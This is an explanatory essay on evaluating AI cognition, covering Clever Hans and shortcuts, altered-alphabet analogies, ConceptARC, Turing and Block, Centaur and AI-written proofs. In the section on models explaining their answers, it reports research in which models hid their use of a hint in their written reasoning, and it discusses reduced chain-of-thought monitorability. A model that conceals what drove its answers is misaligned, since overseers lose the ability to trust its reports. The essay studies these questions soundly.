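Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people first suspected the trainer of signalling the answers. But Hans also performed when the trainer was away, and in 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

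The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was reading his questioners, who gave away the answers without realising it. In an ordinary performance, a horse that could add would tap the same number of times as a horse that could read faces, so Pfungst looked for conditions in which the two would tap differently. In one test, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so that neither knew the sum. Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and he also failed when he could not see the questioner's face. By 1907 Pfungst had worked out that Hans stopped tapping when he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression. Hans could read Pfungst even when Pfungst was trying to suppress the signal.

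The earlier observers had also used a control. They tested the horse without its trainer, which ruled out a hoax by the trainer, but someone else who knew the answer was still in front of the horse.

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without the ability being tested. In language models, shortcuts usually rely on the wording of the test. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published a clear example in 2019. Language systems of the time learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another by training on a large collection of labelled pairs. When the second sentence in a pair used only words from the first, it followed about nine times in ten, so a system could do well just by checking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues wrote pairs for which this check gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

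The systems McCoy and colleagues tested, including Google's BERT, did well on the standard test but mostly scored far below 50% on these pairs. A system that merely found such sentences confusing would have guessed and got about half right, so the much lower scores are good evidence that the systems were following the shared-word rule. The researchers called their test HANS.

### Analogies in altered alphabets

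If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem, including many like this one. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

The alphabet appears all over the web, however, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences of letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with invented alphabets. In one, "b" and "u" swap places, so the letter after "t" is "b", and "q r s t" should become "q r s b". In others, they reordered up to 20 letters or used symbols instead. They printed the alphabet above each problem, so solving it didn't require memorising the new order.

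On the simplest problems, about 260 people recruited online did roughly as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models did much worse. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. But people had little advantage over GPT-3 on problems with one added complication, such as a reversed sequence, where they got 36% right and GPT-3 got 33%.

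Lewis and Mitchell also tested number puzzles in which the solver fills in the blank in a three-by-three grid. With the blank in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% while people scored 77%. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple example, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the layout. Yet replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its accuracy. Testing for a shortcut therefore takes more than one variant, because a model can be robust to one superficial change and not to another.

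These models date from 2022 and 2023. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models 1,200 problems in a scrambled alphabet. Half the problems involved neighbouring letters and the other half letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
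| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the harder half. Four of the five models beat that, and OpenAI has since released a newer model than GPT-5.4. Scrambled alphabets are therefore no longer good reason to doubt that the best models can solve simple analogies. However, Long and colleagues used only one alphabet. They also took their problems from a study whose materials have been online since 2024, so some may have been in the models' training data.

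The averages also hide some odd failures. Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right when it had to repair a faulty sequence of letters two places apart in the alphabet, though it averaged about 75% on the other five kinds of problem. A person who could sort and extend such sequences could probably repair them too.

### The rule behind a right answer

Mitchell's group used a different kind of puzzle and also asked models to state the rule they had found. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the well-known abstract reasoning test ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built every task around a basic concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

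In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), Mitchell and colleagues found GPT-4 far behind people on abstract reasoning tasks. Two years later, the best model had caught up. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 tasks and compared them with people from an earlier study. They then sorted the stated rules by hand. An "intended" rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, while an "unintended" one fits the examples in some other way.

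In one task, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave this rule. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour. This fits the examples, but the choice of digits is arbitrary, and the rule led Gemini to a wrong grid.

The table gives the share of right grids, then sorts the rules that came with them. The models could run Python code.

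| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that doesn't fit the examples | Unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When people answered correctly and gave a rule that the researchers could classify, it was the intended rule 91% of the time. This is the source of the usual summary that people give the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. But nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, people would have done no better than o3. That seems unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points.

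The comparison was also uneven, because people saw coloured pictures instead of digits and so could not have used the digits as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from text, which nobody has tested. Their main point is that others had treated high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the models' rules matter for that claim whatever people would do.

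The figures also help to explain o3's lead of about 20 points over Claude. Across right and wrong grids, both models stated the intended rule on about 57% of tasks. About half of o3's lead came from applying intended rules more accurately, and the other half came from right grids for which it stated some other rule. Someone who saw only the leaderboard scores would attribute the whole lead to better abstract reasoning.

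Newer models probably still depend on the digits to some extent. In a preliminary test on the original ARC tasks, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2 still solved most of the tasks, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suggest the model had trained on many ARC tasks in the usual format. Symbols might also be harder for it to keep track of.

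In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. A model with an independent 63% chance on every grid would get all ten right on about 1% of tasks. If it instead got either all or none of the grids right in each task, the figure would be 63%. The models seem to solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. But one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong, so an occasional failure doesn't prove that the model had the wrong rule.

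Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations. Tasks that called for the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, produced similar activations even when the designers had built them around different concepts. The models may therefore have formed general categories other than those the test was built to measure, but similar activations alone don't show that a model uses those categories to find its answers.

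### Whether a model can say how it got an answer

The ConceptARC analysis depends on the models having used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they checked. This is reassuring, but a study of addition shows that it's a weaker check than it may seem.

In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the total, a little over 90. Another computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

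The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. Its account would have passed a check like the one in the ConceptARC study, because the school method also gives 95. An answer that matches the stated rule is much stronger evidence that the model used that rule when the answer is wrong in a way that only that rule would produce. Gemini's rule about the smallest shapes is a possible example. When a right answer comes with the intended rule, many other methods could have produced the same grid.

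People's accounts of themselves are unreliable too. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. The rules people gave in the ConceptARC study may therefore also differ from what they did.

Written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it can be part of the computation. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. To solve a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. Researchers can test whether the text matters by inserting a mistake into it and seeing whether the answer changes.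 When a group at Anthropic did this in 2023, the effect varied greatly between tasks.

Even when a model uses its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may leave out something important. In 2025 another Anthropic team gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen what looked like an independent argument for the answer.

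Models also need to write less than they used to. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models can reason better without written steps if initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also help. They expect this to make models harder to oversee by reading their reasoning. It also leaves less evidence about the models' cognition. If a model solves a problem without writing anything down, any account it gives of its method comes afterwards, as in the 36 + 59 example.

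A model's explanation of its answer is therefore useful mainly as a hypothesis to test. If the explanation is that the model sorted shapes by size, a researcher can build a task in which sorting by size and sorting by position give different answers.

### When a failure hides an ability

Hans lacked an ability that he seemed to have. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a poor result that an ability is missing.

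In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory can affect performance. English grammar allows the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but hardly anyone understands it at first hearing. With time and a pencil, most people can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died, so they already knew the grammar when they failed to understand the sentence.

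Mitchell gives an example from research on infants. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, and he concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers thought the babies did know, but forgot about the toy or could not coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found something similar in small language models. A tester can ask a model whether "The keys is on the table" is grammatical, or check whether the model gives that sentence a lower probability than "The keys are on the table". Several models did well when the researchers compared probabilities but badly when they asked the question. Answering the question also requires a model to understand a request for a judgement and reply to it.

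Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often ignore such differences. For example, researchers had made patterns that look like static to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as an armadillo. The classifier had to pick a label from a fixed list, while people were free to call the picture static, so their different answers don't prove that the machine sees nothing as people do. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a choice of labels and asked which one the machine had picked, they chose correctly more often than chance.

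Earlier researchers had reported that people handled some nested sentences, like the one about the rat, better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noted that the people had received instructions and practice with feedback, while the models had been given no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, which was still less help than the people had received, a large model did better than people on the hardest sentences. It also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried with people. The original human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

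A handful of sentences is very little from which to learn English grammar, so the examples probably revealed a skill the model already had. The objection that they taught the skill would apply equally to the people who had practised.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two kinds of anthropocentric bias in a 2024 paper. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, without considering other possible causes. The other is to dismiss a model's successful method because people don't use it.

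The dispute over altered alphabets is a good test of whether a failure can hide an ability. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that GPT-4 had failed at analogies in these alphabets because it was bad at counting. To find the letter two places after "t" in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate "t" in the list and count forward. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it often used code to look up the letters' positions, though not to work out the analogy, and it then did about as well as people.

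So the original test probably did underestimate GPT-4. It is less clear that counting was the reason, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, which might have helped by itself. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models were generally accurate at naming the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, so an inability to do this can't explain most of their failures on problems with neighbouring letters.

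When Beger and colleagues gave the models ConceptARC tasks as pictures instead of digits, accuracy fell sharply, but the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

| Pictures, with code | Right grids | Intended rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

The models often misread the pictures, for instance by getting the size of the grid wrong. At the same level of effort, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right without code and 29.2% when it could use code to analyse the images. Its score on pictures therefore depends as much on how well it reads images as on how well it reasons, and can understate its reasoning. Its score on text can overstate it, because that score includes correct answers that came with unintended rules.

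Millière and Rathkopf's second bias is relevant to those unintended rules. Beger and colleagues describe the rules as different from what people would use, not as wrong, and accept that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes desirable. The important question is how far a rule generalises. In one task about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. This worked on the examples but would fail if the bottom shape were densely coloured. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 isn't the school method either, but it is reasonable for small numbers. It would be fair to call it a shortcut only if it failed on sums that the school method gets right.

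However, a defender of a model could blame any failure on performance. To make the claim testable, the defender has to say what interfered and show that the model succeeds without it. Webb and colleagues tried to do this, which makes their reply more useful than a general remark that tests can be unfair.

### Telling the two errors apart

The most common control is a variant of the task that needs the same ability but removes the suspected shortcut. It helps to check separately that the model understands the new format, as Lewis and Mitchell did. Without this check, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the model had been using the shortcut or that the variant added a difficulty of its own.

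Variants can also have flaws, so it often takes several rounds of experiments to find out what caused a result. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down. The infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When the climber bounced in the hindering scenes instead, the infants preferred the hinderer. The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no preference either way. Research on language models rarely gets this much scrutiny, partly because new models replace old ones before researchers have settled their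 disagreements about them.

People and models also need to be tested under comparable conditions. A matched version of the ConceptARC study would give some people the grids as digits. If they also began to sort shapes by the digits that represent their colours, the format would explain at least some of the models' shortcuts. Instructions, practice and time need to match too, as Lampinen's result shows.

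Repeated trials, which *Humanity's First Exam* used to measure consistency, can also show whether a model solves a task the same way each time. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of their test grids three times. The overall accuracy and mix of rules hardly changed, but each model's rule stayed in the same category across all three runs in only about 55% of cases. A model may therefore find the intended rule on one run and a shortcut on the next, and a researcher who saw only one run could wrongly conclude that the model "uses" whichever one appeared.

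The most informative control is to predict the particular mistakes a model would make under each explanation. Suppose "b" and "u" have swapped places in the alphabet and a model has to continue "q r s". The right answer is "t" in both the altered and the ordinary alphabet, so this problem can't show which one the model used. If it has to continue "r s t", the right answer is "b". A model that has fallen back on the ordinary alphabet will write "u", which would support Lewis and Mitchell's explanation. A model that has found the right place but counted one letter too far will write "v", which would support Webb's.

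In 2023, McCoy and colleagues predicted that GPT-4, because it was trained to predict text, would make more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise the same. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When the researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview a year later, it was much more accurate than GPT-4 on many tasks, but still did better when the right answer was likely text.

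## Whether behaviour alone could ever settle the question

Suppose a model passed every test anyone could devise, with no leaked questions, no shortcuts and no change in behaviour when it suspected a test. People would still disagree about whether it understood anything. Some would think it unreasonable to ask for more evidence, while others would think a machine could do all this without understanding a word. Alan Turing made the classic argument for the first position, and Ned Block made the one for the second.

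### Turing's game and Block's table

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too unclear to discuss, with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing's reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. We can't observe other people's thoughts, so we judge that they think from what they say and do.
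2. We should not demand more of a machine just because it is a machine.
3. In long typed conversations, questioners can't tell this machine from a person.
4. Therefore, we have as much reason to believe that this machine thinks as that another person does.

Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a human and lose the imitation game. He treated winning as enough to show thought, but not as necessary for it.

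The first premise leaves something out. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that when we meet another person, we also know that they are built much as we are. If a stranger adds two long numbers correctly, we assume she carried digits, because people learn to do that at school and can't memorise millions of sums. We know much less about how a language model is likely to add them.

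In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and sends its next line.

1. There are only finitely many typed conversations of a given length.
2. A machine could therefore store a sensible reply for every point in every one of them.
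3. By looking up these replies, it would do as well as an intelligent person in any conversation of that length.
4. A machine that only looks up stored replies is not intelligent.
5. Therefore, a machine could be able to hold any such conversation sensibly without being intelligent.

Block said that his machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

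The two conclusions are compatible because Turing's is about what we have reason to believe, while Block's is about what intelligence is. Good conversation could be strong evidence of intelligence even if Block is right, just as a wet pavement is good evidence of rain even though a hose can also wet it.

### How large the table would be

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and receives inputs of exactly 100 tokens, or about 75 words. The number of possible inputs is

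50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most possible inputs of 100 tokens are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible inputs. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, so if it stored a reply to every one of these inputs, each byte would have to hold about 5 × 10⁸⁷ replies.

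So no real model is Block's machine. A model that reliably answers new questions must use the same weights to compute answers for a vast number of inputs. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that Turing's test can therefore still count as evidence of intelligence, because no machine that could exist in our universe would pass it by looking up its answers in a table.

Block had anticipated the point about size. He replied that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too. If someone defines a good driver as a person who has never caused an accident, a person who has never driven is a counterexample, and would be one even if everyone happened to drive.

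Ruling out a table also tells us very little about which procedure a model does use. Imagine two calculators that multiply whole numbers and never make a mistake. One uses the school method. The other repeatedly halves the first number, ignoring remainders, while doubling the second, and then adds up the doubled numbers that stand next to an odd one. For 13 × 24 it gets

| Halved | Doubled | Counted? |
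| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 24 | yes |
| 6 | 48 | no |
| 3 | 96 | yes |
| 1 | 192 | yes |

and 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. Neither calculator uses a table of answers, and both work for numbers of any size. No list of their answers, however long, could tell them apart.

Perfect performance makes the method harder to identify, because mistakes are often the best clue to it. Timing might still help, since the second calculator needs four rows for 13 × 24 but five for 24 × 13, while the school method takes about as long either way. But a designer could add a pause to hide the difference.

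Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. Probability theory makes the idea precise. If A and B are two possible mechanisms, then

odds of A over B after a test = odds before × (chance of the result if A) / (chance of the result if B)

If mechanisms A and B always produce the same behaviour, every test result is equally likely under both, so no number of tests can change the odds of A over B. If A would pass a particular test 90% of the time and B only 10% of the time, a single pass multiplies those odds by nine. Behavioural experiments can therefore be very good at telling mechanisms apart, but only if the mechanisms would behave differently.

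### Understanding as an ability

One reply to Block is that behaviour alone can settle whether a system understands something. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that many words for mental states describe what a person is disposed to do, much as calling a glass fragile means that it would break if someone dropped it. On this view, understanding fractions is just being able to respond well to them in enough situations. Behaviour would already show us that the understanding was there, though looking inside could tell us what causes it.

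Teachers say that a pupil understands a method if the pupil can solve unfamiliar problems, explain the method and find the mistake in a classmate's work. They don't need to examine the pupil's brain.

Block's table is difficult for the dispositional view because it responds well in every situation it covers. A defender could object that a table for 100 tokens has no reply to an input of 101, but Block could make the table large enough to cover a human lifetime of inputs. The defender could also accept that the table understands, which is consistent but hard to believe. The most attractive option is to require that the ability not come from storing every case separately. But this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so a defender who adds it concedes that behaviour is not all that matters.

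"Enough situations" is also vague. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss how similar to people a system must be to count as having beliefs. On a very permissive account, a chess computer might qualify. On a strict one, a believer must feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts the belief, as people usually do. Tests can show which of these conditions a model meets, but not which ones it must meet for the word "belief" to apply.

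Someone who says that a model understands a story may be using the word in Ryle's sense, to predict how the model will answer questions about the story, and tests can confirm that prediction directly. Someone else may mean that the model has built up a representation of the characters and events, which is a claim about its internals. These two people can agree on every test result and still seem to disagree about whether the model understands the story.

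### Which explanation is best

People who infer understanding from behaviour often don't define it as behaviour. They argue that understanding is the best explanation of what the model does. *Deflating Deflationism* examines two common ways of resisting that inference. The first appeals to failures. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests, but no better than chance on anyone else's, has probably memorised the tutor's questions. Applied to a model, the argument is:

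1. If the model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. It fails on one such task.
3. Therefore, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this pattern of argument but warn that a failure may have some other cause. The argument couldn't be used against a model that never failed.

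The second way would still be available, because it appeals to how the model works or how developers trained it. A critic might say that the model can't be reasoning because it is only predicting the next token. This objection succeeds only if the next-token explanation competes with the reasoning explanation and is better than it.

Predicting the next token and reasoning are often compatible. To predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a piece of logic, and reasoning is one way to do that. Similarly, a description of a person's neurons doesn't show that she wasn't thinking. "It predicts the next token" is also a poor explanation because it would fit any output. It applies equally to a model that keeps track of what each character in a story knows and to one that matches familiar phrases, so we can't use it to predict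 which new stories will confuse the model.

This is a good answer to the slogan, but it doesn't address more specific rival explanations. "The model repeats whatever the label on the bag says" does compete with "the model tracks what the person can see", and the two make different predictions about a transparent bag.

Grzankowski and colleagues are cautious about attributing consciousness to models. A model's training text is full of people describing their experiences, which would explain why it writes such descriptions whether or not it has any experiences. They are more willing to credit models with beliefs, on an account such as Jerry Fodor's, where a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the right part in causing behaviour. They suggest treating it as reasonable to attribute beliefs to models until someone finds a good reason not to, partly because so many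 users already talk about models in this way.

That last reason seems weak. Developers train chatbots on human writing to answer as a helpful person would, so people would probably talk about chatbots this way whether or not the chatbots had beliefs. If a belief is an internal state with a particular causal role, behaviour can suggest that a model has one, but the obvious way to check is to look for that state inside the model.

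### The Centaur dispute

Psychologists had a similar argument about a real model, Centaur, although they mainly asked whether it works like a human mind. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Only the tokens for those choices counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict what people did, whether or not it was the best choice.

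Researchers scored Centaur's predictions of each person's choices with the same penalty that developers use to train language models. For people whose data they had kept out of training, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the original Llama. These scores mean that the models typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

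Centaur also coped with some new situations. In the "two-step task", people choose between two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. They then choose between two aliens, who may or may not hand over treasure. Psych-101 includes this game with rockets but not with magic carpets. On the carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, a specialised model 0.61 and Llama 0.63 (lower scores are better).

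Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but Binz agreed in an interview with The New York Times (2025) that it did not yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box". In the same article, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring", because the team had not built Centaur on any theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism, so it could lead to a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition.

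Other critics tried to show that Centaur could predict people's choices without understanding the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the list of past choices, it still beat them on two.

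A program can predict people's choices better than chance from their previous choices alone, without any information about what the experiment was about. If people choosing between two options repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a program that always gives a repeat a probability of 80% will have an average log loss (lower is better) of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for one that gives each option 50%.

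The result with the letter J is less damaging to Centaur than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict a participant's choices, and the transcript below the false instruction still described the task and showed the participant's earlier choices. If that participant had often pressed other keys, a sensible person predicting the next choice would ignore the instruction too. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any altered version. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought the study had shifted the burden of proof onto Centaur's defenders but that the broader research programme "is not refuted".

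In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to match Centaur without training a model on human choices. They gave five general-purpose models a file about the rewards in the two-step task and compared the models' choices with 300 human decisions. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. They argue that systems without humanlike cognition can therefore fit human behaviour about as well as Centaur does.

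The experiment supports this less well than it appears to from the numbers. The file listed which aliens would hand over treasure in each round, which the human players could not know before they chose. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current round's rewards from two of the models, the models' scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as a coin toss. The researchers also had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times, and they describe the comparison with Centaur as approximate.

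Even if a general-purpose language model matched Centaur exactly, it would not be a counterexample like Block's table. Nearly everyone agrees that a table isn't intelligent, but whether general-purpose language models have cognition is disputed. The match might mean that both models have it or that neither does.

Da Pelo and colleagues argue more convincingly that many different internal processes could produce the same choices. They also compared Centaur with what psychologists believe people do in the two-step task, such as updating the value of each option after every reward and holding only a few items in memory. Centaur met one of four requirements, keeping information available from one choice to the next. But they judged this from Centaur's design, partly because its weights stay fixed during the game. A network with fixed weights could still keep a running estimate of each alien's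 value in its activations, which they did not examine.

Behaviour has provided better evidence against Centaur as a model of the human mind. Science (2025) reported critics' findings that it could recall more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's next choices well but acts less like them when it plays alone. In one game, it never adapted in some runs after the better option changed. When Centaur predicts a person's choices, seeing their real choices at every step keeps its predictions close to their behaviour, but when it plays alone, its own odd choices become part of the history. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike play in their own simulations, so the result seems to depend on the game and on what researchers measure.

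A mismatch of this kind can rule out the claim that Centaur works as people do, but a match isn't enough to establish it. We can't tell from either result whether Centaur understands the experiments in some non-human way.

The best evidence for the defence comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

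R = (ln k − penalty with altered text) / (ln k − penalty with full text)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the penalty for guessing. R was 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" also replaced the details of what people saw and won, and to −0.26 when little more than the past choices remained. For a model with two options and a penalty of 0.44 on the full text, these values of R correspond to penalties of 0.48, 0.72 and 0.76.

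So, on average, these models did not succeed by continuing a pattern of choices. But the size of the drop probably overstates how much they rely on the details. A model that had merely lost information could guess and score 0. Scores below 0 mean the models were confidently wrong, perhaps because the altered text looked so unlike their training data. Also, Oh and Gobet did not run this test on Centaur itself.

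Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is in a given experiment, rather than treating them as theories of cognition. A psychological theory that predicts choices much less well than the model does must be missing something. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers have already used Centaur in this way, revising a simple, readable model of a task until it predicted almost as well as Centaur. This is a sound defence of Centaur as an instrument, whether or not it thinks like a person.

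### Proofs that nobody had written

Centaur had to predict choices that people had already made. New mathematics is stronger evidence of ability because there is no existing answer to copy. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s.

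The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full for a 20-by-20 grid, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only thousands of steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. However one arranges the additions and multiplications, the number needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

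Most of the usual doubts about a test score don't apply here. The proof could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found one. Both proofs also have versions in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so a lenient marker can't have passed a proof with a gap in it.

These proofs justify the claim that AI systems can solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. On the dispositional view, they are also good evidence of mathematical understanding, and the evidence would be stronger if the same systems could explain their proofs and adapt the methods to related problems.

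Proofs checked in Lean are much weaker evidence of how the systems worked than of what they can prove. Blind search can be ruled out for the same reason as a lookup table, because there are too many possibilities. A 200-step proof with ten possible moves at each step would have 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. Something must have guided the search, but it could have been a plan for the whole argument, or a good sense of which step to try next combined with many failed attempts. The system may also have only recombined techniques from existing papers, as mathematicians do too. Lean would accept the same proof in every case, because it checks the argument and not how it was found.

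The proofs also don't imply the other abilities they would if a person had written them, since leading models still sometimes miscount the objects in a picture. If a system had planned its proof, its activations might contain information about a later step well before it wrote that step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations did for "rabbit" before it began the second line of its couplet.

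## What evidence from inside the model adds

When two methods always give the same answers, researchers may still be able to tell them apart by following the computation inside the network. One of the clearest successes involves a very small transformer that learned to add.

### A network that adds by rotation

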